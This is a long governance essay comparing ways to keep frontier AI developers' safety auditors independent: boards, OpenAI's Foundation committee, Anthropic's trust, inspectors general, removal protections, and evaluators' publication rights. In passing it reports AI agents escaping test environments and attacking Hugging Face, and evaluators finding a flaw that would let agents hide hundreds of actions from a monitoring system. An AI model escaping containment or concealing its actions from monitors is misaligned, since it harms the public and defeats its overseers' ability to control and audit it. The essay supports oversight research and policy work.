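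A board has some powers over a chief executive that Congress lacks over a president. It can dismiss the chief executive, cut a project's budget or cancel a release without passing a law. But directors rarely gain from exposing a failure at their own company, because the news hurts its reputation and the value of any shares they own.

Directors can also be too close to the decisions under review. OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). A report criticising Altman's decisions would have gone to a committee that included him. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, but it later gained more power and an outside chair.

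Six months earlier, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors had used a board's greatest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no examples. Their nonprofit board controlled the for-profit business and could put its mission ahead of investors' returns. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the directors resigned. Many employees also held stakes in the company that they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

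Nobody had the legal power to overrule OpenAI's directors or vote them out. They lost because they didn't control the staff or Microsoft's computing power, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without those. By contrast, an agency head who falls out with Congress can't take the agency's employees and budget to a competitor.

EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary of an academic paper, compares this dispute with one at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company wouldn't renew its Israeli licence. Unilever lost billions in market value. The next year it did the opposite of what the directors wanted and gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling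 the ice cream there permanently. The paper argues that people who can override investors, but don't answer to them, may do too much as well as too little, and that OpenAI's directors also defeated their own mission.

Two cases aren't much evidence, and it's unclear how much safety had to do with the dispute at OpenAI. According to the paper, the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". But a law firm that reviewed the dispute for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. If the directors had been able to show staff a specific written finding, such as an auditor's report that a model's safeguards had failed, they might have kept more of them on their side.

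### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave some of this power to a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed it to eventually choose a majority of them. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they wouldn't lose money if Anthropic delayed a profitable model.

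However, the trust works slowly. If a safety auditor warned the trustees about next week's release, the trustees couldn't stop it themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. That is a reasonable remedy for a board that keeps ignoring its auditors, but it's of little use in an emergency.

The trust's designers also added what EIN Presswire calls a "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of investors fire the trustees. The supermajority requirement protects the trustees from a chief executive acting alone but not from investors acting together, and investors would lose the most money from a long delay. The switch has some merit, because trustees who choose their own successors would otherwise answer to nobody. But members of Congress answer to voters rather than to the contractors they investigate.

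### OpenAI's committee under the 2025 terms

OpenAI negotiated its present arrangement with two state attorneys general. It had planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Both states supervise charities, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

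In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to a different plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of a new company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to stopping a release. On safety and security matters, committee members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits. The committee's chair cannot be a company director but can attend all the directors' meetings. The chair also receives everything the directors regularly get, and any extra material they get about safety.

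So the chair learns about as much as the company's directors do. If managers don't tell the directors that agents have escaped from a test, he won't hear about it that way. But the Foundation can also ask for access to the company's research, models and employees. If the company disagrees about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation is better off here than the Justice Department's inspector general, who had no one to settle his dispute with the FBI in 2010.

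Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman had called the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

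Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, found several weaknesses in the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' escapes before the Hugging Face break-in. A congressional committee would have its own staff and the inspector general's to investigate such incidents.

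Independence is another weakness. In September 2026, when the advocates published their report, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation had recently added the heads of two OpenAI customers, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, to both boards at once. So if the company refused to give the committee some records, the Foundation directors settling the dispute would mostly be directors of the company too.

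Paul Christiano's appointment that month improved matters a little. He joined the committee and the Foundation's board, but the OpenAI Foundation gave him only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet OpenAI's promise to have a second director who serves only the Foundation. He may also be more eager than most directors to find problems. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks outsiders should judge developers by verifiable behaviour and results.

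The attorneys general stand behind the committee, and California's memorandum gives its attorney general some continuing rights:

- OpenAI must give notice before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or in its mission.
- Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one Foundation committee twice a year.
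- If the two sides disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides.

These terms work well for detecting a change in OpenAI's structure but much less well for detecting a dangerous model, because the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to send the attorney general its safety committee's findings or to tell him promptly about an incident. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the changes that need 21 days' notice, but not to investigate a break-in. By contrast, when an inspector general writes a letter about "serious or flagrant" problems, the agency head must send it to Congress within seven days.

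### The White House Accord

The federal government's main approach so far leaves the reports inside the company. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

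The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to four layers of controls and audits:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and gets problems fixed
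- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find

The second layer resembles the internal audit function that Schuett recommended. Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, scored 0% on internal audit when Stelling and colleagues assessed their frameworks, so keeping the promise would be a real change for them. Under the fourth layer, auditors would report to directors and not only to the managers they examine, which addresses another common weakness.

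But the signatories didn't agree to send these reports to the government, publish them, or tell anyone if the board committee ignored them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor, put friendly directors on the committee and still say it had kept its word. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The signatories did agree to meet to develop shared standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

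### Would directors be liable?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", conceding that it isn't legally binding. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom Trump appointed to run the federal government's personnel office, claims it has more than moral force. He compares its audits to financial audits and says directors who ignored their auditors would face liability.

His claim depends on a duty that Delaware courts have imposed on directors since a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors must try in good faith to set up a reasonable system for bringing important information to the board. They can be personally liable if they utterly fail to set one up, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Liability is very hard to establish. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* quotes the court as requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise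 oversight".

Shareholders do sometimes get past this bar. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, even though food safety was central to the business. A similar suit might proceed against the directors of a frontier developer if the board had no way of hearing about dangerous models.

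Kupor is therefore partly right. The accord would give written findings to named directors, who might be liable if they never discussed an auditor's report that a model's safeguards had failed.

But if the directors read the report, question the chief executive for an hour and approve the release anyway, they have probably made a bad decision in good faith, which the duty doesn't punish. Delaware courts have also mostly applied the duty to companies that broke the law, not ones that took lawful risks, and breaking the accord isn't illegal. Binding safety laws would give directors more to worry about. California's SB 53, for example, already exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework, as Not For Private Gain points out.

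Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. People harmed by a model can't sue over a breach of the duty. Before a release, shareholders may well want the directors to ignore the auditor, because a delay would cost them money. They are likely to sue only after an accident has cost them more. At OpenAI, shareholders can't vote out the directors, because only the Foundation appoints them.

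Financial audit works better because of the institutions around it. American law requires the audit committees of listed companies to have a charter and consist of independent directors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a public body, also checks the auditors' work. According to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, the board reviews 50 to 60 audits a year at the biggest accounting firms and chooses them by risk, so a company that has just closed a complicated deal may get extra attention. The board publishes its findings, and auditors dread a bad one. Nobody checks the work of an AI auditor under the accord, and licensing auditors, as some legislators propose, would solve only part of that problem.

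### California's suit against OpenAI

State governments, like Congress, can already pass laws, demand records and go to court, and an AI developer's chief executive can't dismiss them. California's attorney general is elected, so he can benefit politically from exposing a powerful company's failures.

Members of the public can't compel OpenAI to do anything, but they can put pressure on California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit his deal with OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states seeking more transparency from OpenAI, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026).

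Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He argues that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards.

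Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents he alleges as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum, but the court-ordered changes would probably matter more.

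No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published, and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta disagrees. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but hasn't answered detailed questions about them. The complaint describes the company's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations" under the 2025 memorandum. He had better formal access than almost any other outsider, but by his account he still couldn't find out what had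 happened.

The suit names the Foundation as well as the company, so Bonta is suing the body that was supposed to oversee the company on the public's behalf. He also has conflicting interests. The 2025 memorandum includes OpenAI's commitment to keep its headquarters in California. The state drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A state that depends on a company's growth may hesitate to slow it down, although Bonta did sue four months after the break-in.

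To give the attorney general earlier warning next time, a settlement with OpenAI could require its internal auditors and outside assessors to send him reports of serious incidents at the same time as they send them to the Safety and Security Committee. If that rule had applied in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, he could have started asking questions roughly six weeks before the break-in. He would also need technical staff who could understand the reports.

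## Appointment, dismissal and budget

An auditor will hesitate to send a critical report to a board or an attorney general if the chief executive can then dismiss her. Governments reduce this risk with rules on who appoints watchdogs, who can remove them and who controls their budgets.

| | Who chooses | Term | Who can remove, and how | Who sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory inspector general (presidential appointee) | The President, with the Senate's consent, "without regard to political affiliation" | No fixed term | The President, after giving Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons | Congress, separately from the rest of the agency |
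| US Comptroller General, who heads GAO | The President, with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders suggest names | One term of fifteen years | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution citing a reason such as neglect of duty | Congress |
| Swedish parliamentary ombudsman | Parliament | Fixed | Parliament, if it loses confidence in the ombudsman | Parliament |

The Comptroller General has the most secure job of the three, and none has ever been removed. The term is longer than any president can serve and can't be renewed, so a president can't offer reappointment in return for a lenient audit. Removal by joint resolution normally requires the president's signature as well as the approval of both houses, so neither branch can easily act alone.

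Sweden's parliament can remove an ombudsman more easily, but the ombudsmen investigate government agencies, not parliament. Inspectors general are in a weaker position because the President, who can dismiss them, also runs the agencies they examine.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The 17 included all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet agencies, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

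The law let Trump remove them, but not without the thirty days' notice. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the wording on reasons, which requires a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin wrote to Trump that Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. (Grassley and Durbin counted 18 offices, where most reports say 17.)

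Congress had tightened this rule in 2022, and Trump ignored the stronger version. In 2020, he had followed the weaker one by giving notice before removing several inspectors general, but his only explanation was that he "no longer" had "confidence" in them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*.

Eight of the 17 sued to get their jobs back. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). To win reinstatement, they had to show irreparable harm (roughly, harm that money can't make up for later). Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that being unable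 to work for thirty days didn't qualify. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

Reyes put off deciding whether the government owed them back pay, because the Supreme Court was about to consider a related case.

### The law in late 2026

The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It held, by six votes to three, that Congress can't require the President to have a good reason for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's view that all executive power belongs to the President, who must be able to remove the officers who use it. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical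 tradition". Caputo's main model for protecting safety staff therefore survived only as an exception.

*Slaughter* doesn't settle the inspectors general's case. The notice rule lets the President dismiss them for any reason if he explains it first, which restricts him much less than the law the Court struck down. But government lawyers argue that even this limit is unconstitutional. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), which called at-will removal the "overwhelming default rule". In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. She still hadn't ruled on back pay.

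The Supreme Court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of another official. On 26 October, Furman (2026) ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* for one such officer, Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed without giving her a reason. Civil service law required cause, advance notice and a chance to respond, and the judge held these limits on dismissal constitutional. He reinstated her retroactively and awarded back pay up to the date she accepted another job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The department says it will appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*.

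Other cases could change the law on dismissal again. A federal appeals court was due in the autumn to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026). In December, Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reported that a similar lawsuit could go ahead.

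Comey did better than the inspectors general partly because the statute governing her job limited the reasons for dismissing her. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* describes a bill the House of Representatives passed in 2020 that would have given inspectors general similar protection. The bill never became law. After *Slaughter*, such a law would probably be easier to defend for the 35 inspectors general whom agency heads appoint than for those the President appoints.

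This constitutional law concerns restrictions on the President, so it doesn't limit what a private company can promise its auditors.

### What a notice rule is worth

The notice rule has so far helped the dismissed inspectors general very little. It was supposed to give Congress time to object, but the law sets no penalty for ignoring it. Lawfare (2025) argued two days after the dismissals that the watchdogs' independence depended less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended them.

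Congress had been more effective in 1981, when President Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general on his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, 2023). By April he had renominated five of them and his administration had promised to support the system, which eased the concerns of the congressman leading a hearing on the removals (Congressional Research Service, 2020). For decades afterwards, new presidents generally left inspectors general in place. That custom probably protected them better than the notice rule did, but Trump could break it without going to court.

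The 2022 law also limits whom the President can put in temporary charge after dismissing an inspector general, and this part has worked better. The deputy normally takes over, and if the President wants someone else, he must choose a senior employee from an inspector general's office. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, finds that the administration has mostly complied, though it denies that Congress can limit removals. As a result, career officials run most of the offices without a confirmed head.

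The President can still install allies if the Senate agrees. The Senate has confirmed eight of his nominees, and Executive Functions describes them as unusually political on the whole. One of them, the Defense Department's new inspector general, froze a staff proposal to review military strikes on suspected drug boats because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first. But the Labor Department's new inspector general, a former Republican congressman, has aggressively investigated Trump's Labor Secretary. A political background is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict how an appointee will act.

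An AI developer could copy the rule on temporary replacements. If the chief executive removes the head of audit the week before a release, the deputy should take over automatically, with the same files and access, so that the removal does much less to weaken oversight.

### Money

A chief executive can also weaken a watchdog by cutting its budget. Inspectors general have some protection because Congress decides their funding, and the President's budget must show how much each of them asked for. If the President proposes less and an inspector general thinks that would seriously hinder the work, the budget must include the inspector general's comments.

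GAO depends on Congress for its budget, not on the agencies it audits. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting that budget by about half, but Congress didn't adopt the cut. In Britain, a special committee of MPs, rather than the Treasury, reviews the National Audit Office's budget request.

Inspectors general discovered in 2025 that a legal right to money isn't enough. They share a Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which sets standards, trains staff and hosts many of their websites. The council asked for $22.5 million for the 2026 financial year. According to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, only $1.85 million would be new money directly from Congress, and the rest would come mostly from contributions by 72 inspector general offices.

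The council of inspectors general couldn't spend its money until the White House budget office released it, and on 26 September 2025 the office told the council that it wouldn't release it. A spokesperson said inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, said that the office had withheld at least $28 million, which Congress had approved and inspectors general's offices had already paid in. Dozens of inspectors general lost their websites, so readers could no longer find their reports there.

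Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), also objected, asking the budget office to explain its decision and promptly reverse it. In November the office released nearly $4.3 million to keep the council running until 30 January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). The dispute still led to a lawsuit, and CREW's *CIGIE complaint* (2025) argues that withholding the money targeted every inspector general's office.

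The administration has also restricted hiring in individual offices. When the Justice Department's inspector general's office declined to investigate allegedly political dismissals at the FBI, it partly blamed "limited resources", Executive Functions notes. A tight budget makes it harder to tell whether the office lacked the staff to investigate or was afraid to.

### Job security in a private company

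Civil service law restricts dismissal, but in every US state except Montana, a private employer can normally dismiss an employee for any reason except an illegal one, such as race or retaliation for some kinds of whistleblowing. OpenAI, for example, dismissed some of its employees in October 2026.

A company can promise more than this in a contract, such as a fixed term for the auditor and limited grounds for dismissal. But if the company breaks the contract, American courts will usually award money and rarely order it to take the auditor back. The employer may have to pay, but it still gets rid of the watchdog, which is similar to the result Reyes reached.

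Data protection officers check whether organisations handle personal data lawfully. Article 38 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from telling these officers how to do their work and from dismissing or penalising them for doing it. The officers report directly to the highest level of management.

An employer may try to get round a ban on dismissing an officer for doing their job by giving another reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was outsourcing the work. Article 38 of the GDPR might have allowed that, but German law also required a serious reason for dismissal, and a reorganisation didn't count. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that countries may set stricter rules like Germany's, as long as these don't prevent the dismissal of officers who are unqualified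 or fail to do their job. Germany's Federal Labour Court then held that the dismissal was invalid.

A second German case shows why protection against dismissal needs exceptions. The chip manufacturer X-FAB Dresden had removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. In February 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. The Federal Labour Court later upheld the removal. An AI developer's auditor who also approved model releases would have a similar conflict.

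Banks offer a closer comparison, because their heads of risk can stand in the way of very profitable business. Under a 2013 EU directive, a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. The head of risk must also be able to go directly to those directors.

Paul Moore, who ran regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, didn't have this protection. He says he lost his job in 2004 because he warned that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS said he lost it in a reorganisation, and a review by the accounting firm KPMG rejected his claims. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. The case shows how easily a company can present the removal of a risk manager as routine, though it doesn't prove that Moore was dismissed for his warnings. The EU rule would have required the directors to approve the decision, but directors who shared the chief executive's desire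 for growth might have approved it anyway.

The Institute of Internal Auditors likewise expects the board to approve the chief internal auditor's appointment and removal, as well as the audit budget. Unlike the EU rules, the Institute's professional standards aren't law, so a developer can ignore them.

Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission shows that an American authority can limit who may dismiss a technology company's internal overseers. Only an independent committee of the board, and not the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can remove the officers who run Meta's privacy programme. This protection doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and in 2023 the commission accused Meta of breaking the settlement, which Meta denied. But Meta can't drop the rule on its own, as it could if the rule were a voluntary policy.

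### A contract for a chief safety auditor

Suppose a developer in California hires a chief safety auditor for $2 million a year. The board's safety committee chooses her and signs the contract. Each clause borrows from one of these precedents, but a determined company could get round all of them:

| Clause | What the contract promises | How the company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Six years, not renewable | Abolish the post in a reorganisation, or give her work to a new team |
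| Grounds for removal | Serious misconduct, incapacity or neglect of duty, with a vote of the independent directors | Find a minor breach of security rules, put her on paid leave, or make the job so unpleasant that she resigns |
| Severance | Full salary for the rest of the term | Pay it, or offer more in exchange for her silence |
| Equity | None; the company pays her entirely in cash | Hint at a senior job with shares when her term ends |
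| Budget | A fixed yearly sum in an outside account | Block new hires, charge her team for overheads, or deny it computing power |
| Temporary replacement | Her deputy takes over until the board chooses a successor | Remove the deputy first |

Severance is the weakest protection for the post. If the company dismisses her after two years, it owes her $8 million, which is small compared with a release worth billions. The money would still help her to speak up, because she wouldn't be risking her livelihood, but it wouldn't stop the company from removing her before the next release.

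Refusing her equity might also put off good candidates, since shares can make up much of a senior researcher's pay at an AI developer. Letting her keep shares from a previous job at the company would be worse, since she would lose money whenever her findings delayed a successful product. The company could instead buy those shares from her at a fair price before she started.

The grounds for removal need the most careful drafting. An auditor who takes documents to directors or regulators is especially vulnerable to an accusation of leaking, the reason OpenAI gave for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner. Her contract should specify that reporting to an approved outsider is never misconduct. It should also let an independent arbitrator rule on whether the company has a valid reason before she is removed, and require the company to preserve her access until the ruling. Paid leave of more than a few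 days should count as removal, although the company may need to suspend her at once if there is good evidence that she has stolen a model's weights.

The auditor's budget should include computing power as well as money. Even with $20 million in an outside account, she can't repeat a dangerous-capability test if the company won't give her team enough chips. The contract should therefore reserve a fixed amount of computing time and let the safety committee release it without the chief executive's signature. Otherwise the chief executive could withhold computing time from her, much as the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's council.

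The hardest problem is that the auditor and the company can agree to cancel the contract. If the company offers her $20 million to leave quietly, she may accept, and nobody else would normally have the right to object. The contract should therefore give someone outside management the right to enforce it. At OpenAI this could be the Foundation's safety committee, although most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

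California's attorney general would be a stronger choice to receive notice of the auditor's dismissal. OpenAI already has to notify him before it makes material changes to the safety committee's authority, and a settlement of his lawsuit could require the same before it removes the auditor. Thirty days' notice would protect the auditor much more than it protected the inspectors general, because the attorney general could ask a judge to stop the dismissal before it took effect. If the company dismissed the auditor without notice, it would violate a court order as well as a contract.

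## The right to publish and to escalate

An auditor with a secure job can still write a report that only the managers it criticises read. The law gives government watchdogs ways to avoid this, and agency heads who can stop an inquiry must tell Congress when they do. An AI developer's outside evaluators have only the publication rights they can negotiate, and its own safety staff usually have none.

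### How findings leave a government agency

Inspectors general publish most findings in ordinary reports, which they must post online even if the agency head dislikes them. The law bars them from publishing some material, such as classified information, and agencies sometimes black out passages. But congressional committees can usually see the full version, and anyone can request the missing passages under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses.

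Half-yearly reports put more pressure on an agency because a problem reappears in them until somebody deals with it. The inspector general must list the recommendations that the agency hasn't carried out and describe any attempt to interfere with the office's independence and any closed audit that wasn't made public. An agency head who ignores a finding in February can expect Congress to read about it in May and again in November. Because the law requires the list, the inspector general can include the finding without choosing to confront the agency.

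A seven-day letter is close to a public accusation, and inspectors general rarely send one. In October 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency wrote one about the agency head's chief of staff, who had refused to cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation. The agency head disagreed with the letter but had to send it to Congress. Inspectors general have long said that the threat of a letter usually gets them what they need, which is plausible but hard to check. They may also avoid sending letters because they depend on the agency head's cooperation for years.

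The heads of the Defense, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments and a few other agencies can stop an inspector general's inquiry for reasons listed in the law, such as national security or an ongoing criminal case. Congress must then receive an explanation.

This "stop but notify" rule has very few known uses. In January 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno used it to defer publication of a report that the Justice Department's inspector general had finished on claims that linked the CIA and Nicaraguan rebels to crack cocaine dealers in California. She did so because of law enforcement concerns. Those concerns had passed by July, and the inspector general published the report.

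The duty to tell Congress probably explains some of this restraint, because an agency head who stops an awkward audit may be questioned about it at a hearing. But agency heads can also obstruct audits less visibly, such as by disputing access to records, as the Justice Department did for years.

An ombudsman has little power beyond publicity. If a department refuses to put right an injustice, Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can lay a special report before Parliament. Doing so did not win compensation for the women whose state pension age had risen. In the case of Equitable Life, an insurer that nearly collapsed in 2000, the ombudsman recommended compensation for customers in 2008 and published a special report in 2009 after ministers rejected some of her findings. In 2010 a new government set aside about £1.5 billion for them. Publicity seems to have helped, but the government committed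 the money only after two years and an election.

### What evaluators may publish

None of the published agreements with AI evaluators gives them a route to government like the seven-day letter. These agreements mainly cover how much of a report the company can remove and whether readers may know about the removals.

The terms for the pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026 were among the strictest. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary is missing an important finding.

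The summary still contained bad news for OpenAI. METR and Redwood revealed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also said that they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes and that they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research is better. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developer and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behaviour. Under the terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

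Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule lets the company under review decide whether an engineer's account counts. It is reasonable to check her account before publishing it, because she may have misunderstood what happened, but Apollo could have corroborated it by asking two of her colleagues. The right to report a refusal helps a little, because a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to attest to something about monitoring will know roughly where to look.

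An evaluator's right to publish depends on which of Anthropic's three tiers it is in, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish. Those in the second can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The third tier has similar publication rights, and METR is the only evaluator known to be in it. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

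| | What the evaluator may publish | What the company may remove | Can the evaluator tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | A broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | What Anthropic approves | Anything, by withholding approval | Unclear |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers (METR is in the third) | Its findings, without approval | Narrowly defined material, in METR's case | Yes, and it can challenge the redactions |
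| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Unclear | Unclear |

The first tier is formally the weakest, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission to publish can't warn the public about that company if it refuses. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more rights after its current review, which puts some pressure on SecureBio to be agreeable, even if nobody intends that.

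METR's earlier work suggests that voluntary arrangements don't always produce favourable reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its judgement that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small. However, Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR didn't review whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

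### The dispute over editorial control

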